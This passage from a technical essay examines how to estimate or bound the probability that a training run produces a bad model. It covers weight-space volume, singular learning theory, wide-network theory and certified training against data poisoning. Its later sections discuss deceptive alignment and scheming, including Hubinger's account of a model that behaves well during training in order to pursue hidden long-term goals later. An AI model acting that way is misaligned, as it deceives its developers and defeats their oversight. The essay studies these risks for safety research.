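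Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct approach, measuring the volume of *starting* weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume would be almost exactly the probability of the behaviour, so the developer would not have to assume the volume hypothesis. They mention a possible mathematical tool for this but have not yet tried it.

### Bad solutions close to ordinary starting points

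Liu and colleagues found that training reached bad solutions when it started from networks that had memorised random labels. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, starting this way lowered test accuracy by as much as 40 percentage points. Constructing these starting networks required the images but not their correct labels.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved. Plain SGD moved them a relative distance of about 0.9 from a random start, whether the labels were correct or random. After memorising random labels, it moved them only about 0.2 further to fit the correct ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that bad models lie close to almost any random start.

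In a space with millions of dimensions, a bad solution can be near every starting point even if hardly any training runs head towards it. Liu and colleagues ran each of their setups with five seeds, and the runs from ordinary starts gave consistently good results. But five good runs are compatible with a probability p of a bad run as high as 45%. The experiment therefore shows that bad runs are possible but gives little evidence of how often they happen.

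The experiment rules out the version of the volume hypothesis in which plain SGD reaches regions in proportion to their volumes from any starting point, because the bad starting points changed the outcome. The random initial weights must therefore help to spread runs across regions in proportion to volume. Scherlis and Belrose endorse a version of the hypothesis that gives the initial distribution this role.

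Training recovered from the bad starts when the recipe included any two of weight penalties, random image alterations and momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). Volume is a more plausible guide to a recipe's results when they don't depend on the starting point.

This matters for language models because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which might keep later training close to where it started, as the memorised labels did. Measuring volumes under the original random distribution could therefore give the wrong answer for fine-tuning, even if the volume hypothesis were true of pretraining.

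### What singular learning theory adds

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, relates a region's probability to the amount of training data. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner that starts from the initial distribution and gives each setting of the weights w an additional factor of exp(−n × L(w)), where n is the number of training examples and L(w) is the average loss. Adding up the results over a region gives a total Z. The quantity F = −ln Z is the region's free energy, and a lower F means a more probable region. When n is large,

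F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ is the same learning coefficient that describes a basin's shape. It also measures the solution's effective complexity. The λ term comes from the volume of weights with near-lowest loss. With n examples, the weights that matter are mostly those whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest. The volume of weights within c of the lowest loss is proportional to c^λ, so at c = 1/n it is proportional to n^−λ. Taking the negative logarithm gives λ ln n.

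For a good region G and a bad region B, the theory predicts

odds of B against G ≈ exp(−n(L_B − L_G)) × n^−(λ_B − λ_G)

If the two losses are equal, the first factor is 1 and only the difference in λ matters. With a million examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 1,000,000^−0.5, or 1 in 1,000. The table gives the odds for other values, ignoring constants:

| λ_B − λ_G | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
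|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

A small difference in complexity could therefore make bad runs very rare. But if the harmful rule is simpler, the same formula gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour, and more data of the same kind increases those odds. In the question task, for instance, moving the first auxiliary seems simpler than finding the main verb's auxiliary.

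A tiny difference in loss can outweigh odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the simpler rule. Those odds correspond to a difference of about 7 in F, so the good rule catches up if the simpler rule's total loss over the million examples is 7 higher. Two confident mistakes are enough, since giving the correct answer a probability of 3% adds about 3.5 to the loss. This may partly explain why a few examples on which the rules disagree can be so effective, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of their training levels. A real network would not respond as sharply as the ideal learner.

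### Why λ doesn't yet bound the tail

The approximation leaves out constants that don't depend on n. They have little effect on F when n is large, but they multiply the odds. For example, if the bad solution comes in 1,000 separate copies, a 1,000 to 1 advantage for the good solution disappears.

Errors in λ have a much larger effect. For a network with N weights, λ can be as high as N/2, which is its value when the loss curves upwards in every direction. Suppose the good and bad solutions both have a λ of around 10,000. A 0.1% error in one of the estimates then changes the difference between the two λs by 10, which changes the estimated odds by a factor of 10^60 with a million examples.

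V_bad is also hard to estimate because developers can estimate λ only at solutions they already have. If they deliberately created a bad model, for example by poisoning, and found that it had a high λ, this would show only that one way of being bad is unlikely. V_bad depends most on the simplest bad solutions that fit the data, and developers may not have found those. The deliberately bad model might be more complicated than necessary, which would make the recipe look safer than it is.

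The theory also describes a Bayesian learner, but developers train with gradient descent. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares the two. Langevin dynamics, which moves downhill while adding random noise, samples from the Bayesian posterior. SGD follows almost the same equation, with noise from its random batches. The two would match if SGD's noise were equally strong in every direction, the same everywhere in the landscape, and of the right overall size.

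Scherlis and Belrose point out that real SGD noise is stronger in steep directions. Even the ideal process would need an unrealistically long time to explore a large network's landscape, so a run of ordinary length could stop before visiting the most probable regions. They also suggest that Adam partly cancels the advantage of larger regions by rescaling its steps. If so, two developers using the same network and data could have different values of p because they chose different optimisers.

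Tests on transformers are still some way from measuring p. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights. They made small random changes to its weights, making changes that raised the overall loss less likely, as in the Bayesian posterior. For each attention head, they measured how changes in the overall loss varied with changes in the loss on particular tokens. This gave every token a profile across the 16 heads, which they plotted on a map.

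The maps looked very similar for four models with different initial weights and data orders. The same kinds of token, such as numbers or the ends of words, tended to occupy the same areas in each map. This is evidence that typical runs of the recipe develop similar internal structure. However, four similar runs are compatible with up to 53% of runs developing a different structure, and the study did not predict how often each kind of model appears.

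A direct test would use a task with two known rules, such as the parentheses task. Researchers could estimate λ for each rule, predict the share of runs that follow it, and compare the prediction with the actual share in several hundred runs. They could also change the amount of data. If the losses are equal and the λ values differ by 0.5, then 100 times as much data should cut the more complex rule's odds by a factor of ten. The constants cancel in this comparison, so researchers could test the theory even if they couldn't calculate them.

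### Path dependence and deceptive models

Volume is a poor guide to p if training is more likely to reach some regions than others of the same size. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes two extremes of path dependence. When path dependence is high, runs of the same recipe can produce very different models because of what happens during training. When it is low, similar training processes all reach essentially the same simple solution.

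Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cites the BERT models that differed on unfamiliar sentences and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail by chance. For low path dependence, he cites Mingard and colleagues' work and grokking, in which a network performs badly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on an exact solution. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but takes both seriously, along with cases in between.

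But variation between runs doesn't by itself show that volume is a poor guide. If two rules had equal volumes, a process that chose purely by volume would pick each of them half the time. Mingard and colleagues' networks reached dozens of different functions, at frequencies that matched the volumes fairly well. The branching experiments found that some runs settle into a basin early. The volume estimate of p still holds in that case, unless the route training takes makes the share of runs in each basin differ from the basin's share of the volume.

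Hubinger describes how this could happen if training is highly path dependent. Early in training, a model learns about the world and learns rough goals that usually lead to good scores. Correcting the goals brings smaller and smaller improvements, so the model probably comes to understand its own training before its goals are right. Gradient descent can then improve the score quickly by turning the rough goals into long-term ones, because a model with long-term goals has a reason to behave well during training so that it can pursue them later. Once it does, its goals no longer affect its score, and training stops correcting them.

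If this is right, deception is a likely outcome, and whether a run avoids it depends on the order of events. A model that acquired the right goals before it understood its training would stay good. The developer would need to know how often that happens, and could not work it out from the final volumes of good and deceptive models.

With low path dependence, Hubinger argues from simplicity instead. A well-behaved model's goal has to describe what the developers want, or where to find it. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out the desired behaviour from its knowledge of the world. He assumes that every sufficiently capable model needs this knowledge anyway, so the deceptive model is simpler overall. Speed favours the well-behaved model, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning each time it acts.

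If λ captures the same kind of simplicity, a deceptive solution that fits the data equally well would have a smaller λ, and p would be close to 1. If Hubinger is wrong about which model is simpler, p could be close to 0. Low path dependence therefore makes moderate values of p less likely, but it doesn't determine whether p is near 0 or near 1. If p is near 1, retraining with a new seed would hardly help, because nearly every run would be deceptive.

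In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith gives about a 25% probability that a somewhat better than human-level model, trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks, would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later. He also warns that strong path dependence could lock in such a goal early, even if SGD would otherwise favour a different kind of model.

Carlsmith's 25% could mean that each run has an independent 25% chance of producing a scheming model, or that there is a 25% chance that nearly every run produces one, so it is not an estimate of p for any one recipe. Retraining could help only in the first case, so a developer can't use the number to decide whether to retrain or change the recipe.

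### Counting possible models

A counting argument is part of the case for expecting schemers. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form, in which an X is much more likely than a Y if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y. Here, a model with almost any long-term goal might scheme, while only a few goals would make a model behave well for the right reasons. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version, which counts possible goals, from a "hazy" one, which claims only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight.

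Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning gives a false conclusion about ordinary learning. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets the other problems wrong, so a counting argument predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but in practice networks learn to generalise.

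Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe poisoned classifiers with near-perfect training accuracy and less than 53% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, despite having bad solutions all around it. Belrose and Pope conclude that treating every possible outcome as equally likely is a mistake, especially since the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. With only two categories, "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event would have a probability of 50%.

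This is a convincing objection to counting functions or goals as if each were equally likely. It doesn't apply in the same way to measuring volume, which counts each function in proportion to how much of weight space produces it. In the addition example, the few functions that generalise must take up a far larger share of weight space than their share of the possible functions. We can't determine from the number of possible goals whether schemers take up more or less of weight space than well-behaved models.

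The addition example is also less reassuring about schemers than about overfitting. A network that overfits does badly on new ordinary data, but a schemer would do well on it. Training's bias towards functions that generalise could therefore exclude overfitting without excluding scheming. People have also spent decades choosing architectures and training recipes that score well on test data, but they have had no comparable way to choose ones that avoid scheming, because a schemer may pass the tests.

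Belrose and Pope have further reasons to doubt that schemers are common. They argue that a goal is a description of how a model behaves, and that training shapes this behaviour directly rather than filling a separate slot that could hold almost any goal. They also expect networks to favour functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

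If they are right, scheming isn't the default, and Hubinger's simplicity argument is much weaker. That would be very good news about the typical run, but it wouldn't determine p, which could still be 1% or 1 in a million. A preference for gradual functions would reduce V_bad, but nobody has measured by how much.

Belrose also co-wrote the study of local volume, which ends with the hope that such estimates will help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. Researchers could start by training a model to scheme and comparing its estimated volume with that of an ordinary model. A smaller estimate for the schemer would support Belrose and Pope's view about that one model, unless the method had underestimated the schemer's volume by more than the ordinary model's.

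## Proofs that cover every run

Volume estimates depend on an unproved assumption about where training ends up. A proof could instead start from the training recipe and show that some property holds for every run, or for all but a fraction ε of runs. Mathematicians can already prove such results for simple models and simple properties. Such proofs are much harder for networks that learn complicated rules, and for the faults that developers most want to rule out.

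### Models whose spread can be calculated

A loss is strictly convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph in between. Such a loss has at most one minimum, so all runs that reach it end with the same weights. Linear regression with a penalty on large weights has such a loss. A developer who trains this model until it reaches the minimum needs only one run to know what the recipe produces.

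Without the penalty, even a linear model can vary between runs. Suppose a model outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 1. The loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the example perfectly. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so θ₁ − θ₂ never changes. On the new input (1, −1), the trained model outputs θ₁ − θ₂, which depends entirely on the random initial weights.

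Here we can calculate p, the probability of a bad run, without training anything. If the recipe draws each weight from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, then θ₁ − θ₂ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.14. If a run counts as bad when its output on (1, −1) is above 0.5, then p is about 1 in 5,000. Adding a penalty on large weights would make the loss strictly convex, and training would shrink the difference to zero in every run.

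Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that a similar calculation works for neural networks with infinitely wide hidden layers. The wider the layers, the less each weight has to move to fit the data. In the limit, the network's output changes linearly with its weights during training, although it can still be a complicated function of the input. With a squared loss, the fully trained network's output on an input x is

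f(x) = A(x)Y + [f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X)]

X is the set of training inputs, Y is the list of correct answers and f₀ is the untrained network. A(x) is a list of numbers for how strongly each training example affects the output at x. It comes from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. At infinite width the kernel is the same for every run, so A(x)Y is also the same. The part in brackets is what remains of the initial random function after training. It is zero on the training inputs but can be large elsewhere, like θ₁ − θ₂ in the two-weight model.

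At infinite width, f₀ follows a Gaussian distribution over random initial weights, so f(x) does as well. Its mean μ and standard deviation σ both have formulas. If a run is bad when f(x) is above c, then

p = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If c is four standard deviations above the mean, p is about 3 in 100,000.

Lee and colleagues report excellent agreement between the theory and real networks of practical size, including in how much predictions vary between runs. This agreement is about typical variation, but small errors matter much more in the tail. If the real σ is 10% larger than the theory predicts, the chance of exceeding a threshold at four predicted standard deviations is more than four times the calculated value. At six, it is about 25 times.

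### What the infinite-width formula leaves out

The kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed during training, so the network never learns new features (internal detectors suited to its task). Two runs therefore can't develop different algorithms the way Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting transformers did. The formula's bell curve has only one peak, so it can't describe runs whose outputs on the same input form two separate clusters.

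Researchers have extended the theory to networks that learn features, but they treat finite width as a small correction to an infinite limit. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) calculates how much the kernel and the predictions vary between random starts, and finds that the two affect each other during training. Feature learning can reduce the final variation in two-layer networks, but in deeper ones the kernel's variation can build up from layer to layer. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that the variance of predictions falls roughly in proportion to 1/width, though further effects can accumulate late in training.

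The variance alone gives a weak bound on the tail. To get p below 1 in 10,000 from Cantelli's inequality, the threshold has to be about 100 standard deviations from the mean. If the distribution is a bell curve, 3.7 standard deviations are enough. Since the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, a developer who can't assume a bell curve would need a network about 700 times as wide to get the same guarantee.

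### Proofs that training will fit the data

Some theorems about finite networks do include an explicit probability of failure. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study a network with one hidden layer of m units and n training examples. They train the first layer and keep the output weights fixed. If no two inputs are parallel and m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, the squared training error after time t is at most

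e^(−λ₀t) × (initial squared error)

If we call a run bad when it fails to fit the training data, this gives p ≤ δ.

The constant λ₀ is positive and depends on the training inputs. It is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how training on each example affects the predictions for the others. If this eigenvalue stays positive throughout training, every error shrinks. The proof has three main steps:

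1. In a wide network, the matrix at the start is close to its average over random weights, because each entry is itself an average over many hidden units.
2. Since many units share the work, each one's weights need to move only slightly to fit the data.
3. Few units therefore switch on or off for any training example, and the matrix stays close to where it started.

The width required is proportional to n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³), so making δ ten times smaller requires a network 1,000 times as wide. For 1,000 training examples, n⁶/δ³ is 10^24 when δ = 1% and 10^30 when δ = 1 in 10,000. Networks this wide can't be built, so the theorem explains why wide networks train successfully but can't guarantee that a real one will.

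Much of the extra width required for a small δ comes from the method of proof. Du and colleagues chose the simplest probability inequalities to keep the argument clear, and expected that better ones would reduce the requirement. *Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound* (2019) reduces it to n⁴ times a power of log(n/δ). With 1,000 examples, going from δ = 1% to 1 in 10,000 increases the logarithm by only 40%, and even its fourth power would grow less than fourfold. A proof can therefore cover very small failure probabilities with a modest increase in width, whereas repeated training needs about 3/ε clean runs to show that p is below ε.

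But the theorem covers only training error. Its only assumption about the correct answers is that they are bounded in size, so it applies equally to a network memorising random labels. A guarantee that every run will fit the training data therefore doesn't rule out the faults that underspecification can cause, such as those in the parentheses experiment.

### Following all possible runs at once

Certified training aims at properties of the finished model instead. Rather than following a single list of weights through training, the computer follows a set that is guaranteed to contain every list the recipe could have reached. The simplest kind of set is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, use this procedure:

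1. Start with a box that contains all the allowed initial weights.
2. For the next batch, find limits on the gradient that hold for every setting of the weights in the box and every allowed version of the batch.
3. Subtract the largest possible step from each lower limit and the smallest possible step from each upper limit.
4. Repeat for every batch in the training run.
5. Check whether the required property holds for every network in the final box.

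The last step needs methods that analyse a whole set of networks at once, such as those in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023). If the property holds throughout the final box, it holds for every run, including those nobody has carried out. If the check fails, the developer learns very little, because the box usually contains weights that no run could reach.

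How much bigger the box is than necessary decides whether the method is useful. Take a single weight θ with loss ½(θ − 1)², a learning rate of 0.1 and a start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The gradient is θ − 1, so each step is

θ_new = θ − 0.1 × (θ − 1) = 0.9θ + 0.1

Every step brings any two runs 10% closer together. They start at most 0.2 apart, so after 100 steps they are at most 0.2 × 0.9^100 ≈ 0.000005 apart. All runs end almost exactly at θ = 1.

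Simple interval arithmetic gives a range that is too wide. When θ is between −0.1 and 0.1, the gradient is between −1.1 and −0.9. The computer subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from θ as if the two were unrelated, so the new range is from −0.1 + 0.09 = −0.01 to 0.1 + 0.11 = 0.21. The true range is 0.01 to 0.19. The upper limit of 0.21 combines the largest weight with the gradient at the smallest weight, which can't happen in any run.

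| Steps | True width of the range | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 2,756 |

The calculated range widens by 10% at every step, and after 100 steps it goes from about −1,377 to 1,379. It still contains all the runs, but it is too wide to be useful. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) shows that this problem is general. When the computer subtracts one interval from another, their widths add, so the range can never shrink, even when training is bringing all the runs closer together.

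For one weight, simplifying the step to 0.9θ + 0.1 before applying the limits fixes the problem. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) does something similar for networks. At each step, it solves two optimisation problems per weight to find the exact lowest and highest possible new values, accounting for how the weight and its gradient depend on each other. It then puts the results in a new box, because following the exact relationships through all of training would take too much computation.

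A box still loses information, even if each of its sides is exact. In the two-weight model, suppose both weights start between −0.1 and 0.1. After training, each one can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, but they always add up to 1. The box of all weights between 0.4 and 0.6 also includes pairs that add up to as little as 0.8 or as much as 1.2. The output on (1, 1) is 1 in every run, but from the box alone we can prove only that it is between 0.8 and 1.2.

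Shapes with sloping sides can represent such relationships. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses one kind, zonotopes, to track gradient descent for linear models. With this method, the set of possible models settles to a fixed shape instead of growing forever. Neural networks are harder because their hidden units switch on and off, which a zonotope can't represent exactly.

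### What researchers have certified so far

Most work on certified training is about data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training data. The methods cover every allowed alteration but keep the random seed fixed. FullCert, for example, allows small changes to every feature of every training example and to the test inputs. Its networks have only two or three layers, and its tasks included separating two crescents of points in a plane and telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

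Lorenz and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test examples on which every network in the final box gives the right answer. Starting from random weights, this was about 75% for the crescents and 60% for the digits, where guessing would score 50%. The changes allowed to the digits were tiny, at most 0.0001 per pixel. Larger changes made the guarantees weaker, and also made them vary more between seeds. For the crescents, ten seeds gave these results:

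| Largest change allowed | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 3.6 points |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 4.4 points |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 11.2 points |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 14.8 points |

Each seed has its own certificate, and a good certificate for one seed guarantees nothing about the next.

Sosnin and colleagues certified somewhat larger networks, though for two of their tasks they covered only fine-tuning of the last layers. In the first of these tasks, the network detects eye disease in retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from a new disease category that an attacker might have mislabeled. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. In the second task, the network steers a car, and its final layers have 100, 50 and 10 units.

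The bounds get looser with every step and every layer, so these recipes use very few steps. Sosnin and colleagues trained on handwritten digits for only three steps, each using all 60,000 images. Summers and Dinneen's ordinary image classifier took about 49,000 steps. When Sosnin and colleagues simulated attacks on a network that predicts electricity use, its weights stayed close to their normal path and far inside the certified limits. That suggests the limits are loose, although a stronger attack might have pushed the weights further.

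Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Certified training usually took less than twice as long per step as ordinary training, though it took about ten times as long for the retinal scans. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to cover adding and removing training examples, which is useful for privacy and for removing the influence of particular data from a model. Like the earlier work, it covers changes to the data but not to the random seed.

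*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness. Its method expresses the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem, and solving it gives the worst possible attack exactly. Problems of this type can take exponentially long to solve, and the method has so far produced exact certificates only for small linear models. The paper states that its guarantees apply to one random seed and that earlier methods make the same assumption.

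### Covering random seeds

A developer could adapt these methods to random seeds. Sosnin and colleagues note that the methods could allow any data order by taking limits over the whole dataset at each step instead of over one batch, which would make the box grow faster. The starting box could also cover random initial weights. Weights drawn from a bell curve have no upper or lower limit, but the box only has to contain nearly all the draws. With a million weights, a box that extends seven standard deviations each way would miss about 3 starts in a million. If the developer could prove that every start in the box led to a good model, p would be at most 3 in a million.

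No such proof is possible if the starting box contains even one bad start, however unlikely. The developer would have to cut out the bad starts and bound their probability separately, which requires knowing where they are.

Random starts cause a further problem for boxes, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the outputs. The two-neuron network max(0, ax) + max(0, bx) can learn |x| with a = 1 and b = −1, or with a = −1 and b = 1. Any box that contains both solutions also contains a = b = 0, which gives a network that outputs zero for every input. A single final box therefore can't prove that the recipe learns |x|, even if every run does and the arithmetic is exact.

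The developer could divide the starting box into smaller ones and certify each separately. But halving the range of each weight produces 2^1000, or about 10^301, boxes for a network with 1,000 weights. The boxes might also have to be much smaller, given how sensitive Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers were to tiny changes in their initial weights.

The computer would have to widen the box slightly at every step to cover rounding errors on GPUs as well. Lorenz and colleagues don't do this, and they warn that their software may therefore be slightly inexact, although they expect the effect to be negligible.

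### Proving something about one finished model

It is much easier to prove something about a network after training, when the weights are fixed and only the input varies. A common example is local robustness, which means that the model's answer for a given image stays the same as long as each pixel changes by less than some limit. In the Bayes calculation, a correct proof of this kind is a test with m = 0, because no model that lacks the property can pass.

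Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much such proofs vary between runs. They trained ten small image classifiers on handwritten digits, each with a different seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then tried to prove each model's robustness on the same 100 images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

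The ten models' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. With changes of up to 0.007 allowed per pixel, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst models were 83 points apart. The small sample of 100 images can't explain this spread, since independent random variation across images would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Some of the spread may reflect how hard each model was to analyse, because a failure to find a proof within five minutes doesn't show that a model lacks the property.

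Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of Mars, where the task was to detect frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points for most sizes of change, which is not much more than chance could produce, but it reached 11.8 points for the largest change.

A developer might respond by training several models and deploying the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao call this unsound because it treats the seed as a setting to tune. Their objection is only partly right, because selection can distort the estimate of how the model will do on new images but cannot make a proof about a particular model and image false. To check for such distortion, Le and Cao compared results on two halves of their 100 images. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so the best model on one half would very probably do well on the other. For the Mars images, it fell as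 low as 0.31, and choosing the best seed would have helped much less.

Because the results differ so much between runs, a developer who retrains has to do all the proofs again.

### The need for a formal definition of "bad"

Every method in this section needs an exact mathematical statement of the property to prove. Lorenz and colleagues give a certificate two parts, a precondition that states what can vary and a postcondition that states what must then be true. In *MIBP-Cert*, the postcondition could be about fairness or safety if it can be written as equations and inequalities of a certain type. Their experiments use only correct classification, which is easy to write down because the output for the right class only has to be larger than the others.

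A postcondition for the parentheses task would also be simple. It could require the model to answer "true" on a string of up to 40 symbols exactly when the string follows the nesting rule. A computer can check the rule for any string, so the proof's meaning would be unambiguous.

Deception has no generally accepted definition of this kind. Hubinger's description of a deceptive model concerns why it behaves well in training, and nobody knows how to translate "understands that it is in training" or "playing along" into conditions on a network's weights. An honest model and a deceptive one could give the same output on every training input.

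A developer could instead define the fault by its results, and require that the model never produces a harmful output on any input it might receive. But this needs a formal definition of harm. If the developer uses another neural network to classify outputs as harmful or harmless, the proof only establishes that the classifier would not flag any of the model's outputs on those inputs. The model could still produce harmful outputs that the classifier wrongly labels harmless.

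Unintended goals are just as hard to define. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents seemed to prefer colour to shape, but they may only have been following one colour channel of the image. An agent that seeks yellow things and one that follows the green channel can behave the same way in one set of mazes and differently in another. A developer can formally require an agent to reach the line-shaped object first in a specified list of mazes, but that requirement doesn't specify which goal the agent should have.

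If the formal property F only approximates what the developer cares about, the probability of a bad run has two parts:

p ≤ Pr[the model violates F] + Pr[the model satisfies F but is still bad]

A proof about every run can reduce the first part to zero, but it doesn't affect the second, which depends on how well F captures the fault.

Choosing a property that is stricter than necessary but easy to define can make the second part small. If software limits a car's steering angle to 10 degrees whatever its network outputs, then no run of any recipe can produce a car that steers further, and the proof doesn't need to follow training. This works when a simple limit excludes the harm and still leaves the system useful. Such a limit is much harder to find for a model that writes text or code, because the same output can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another.
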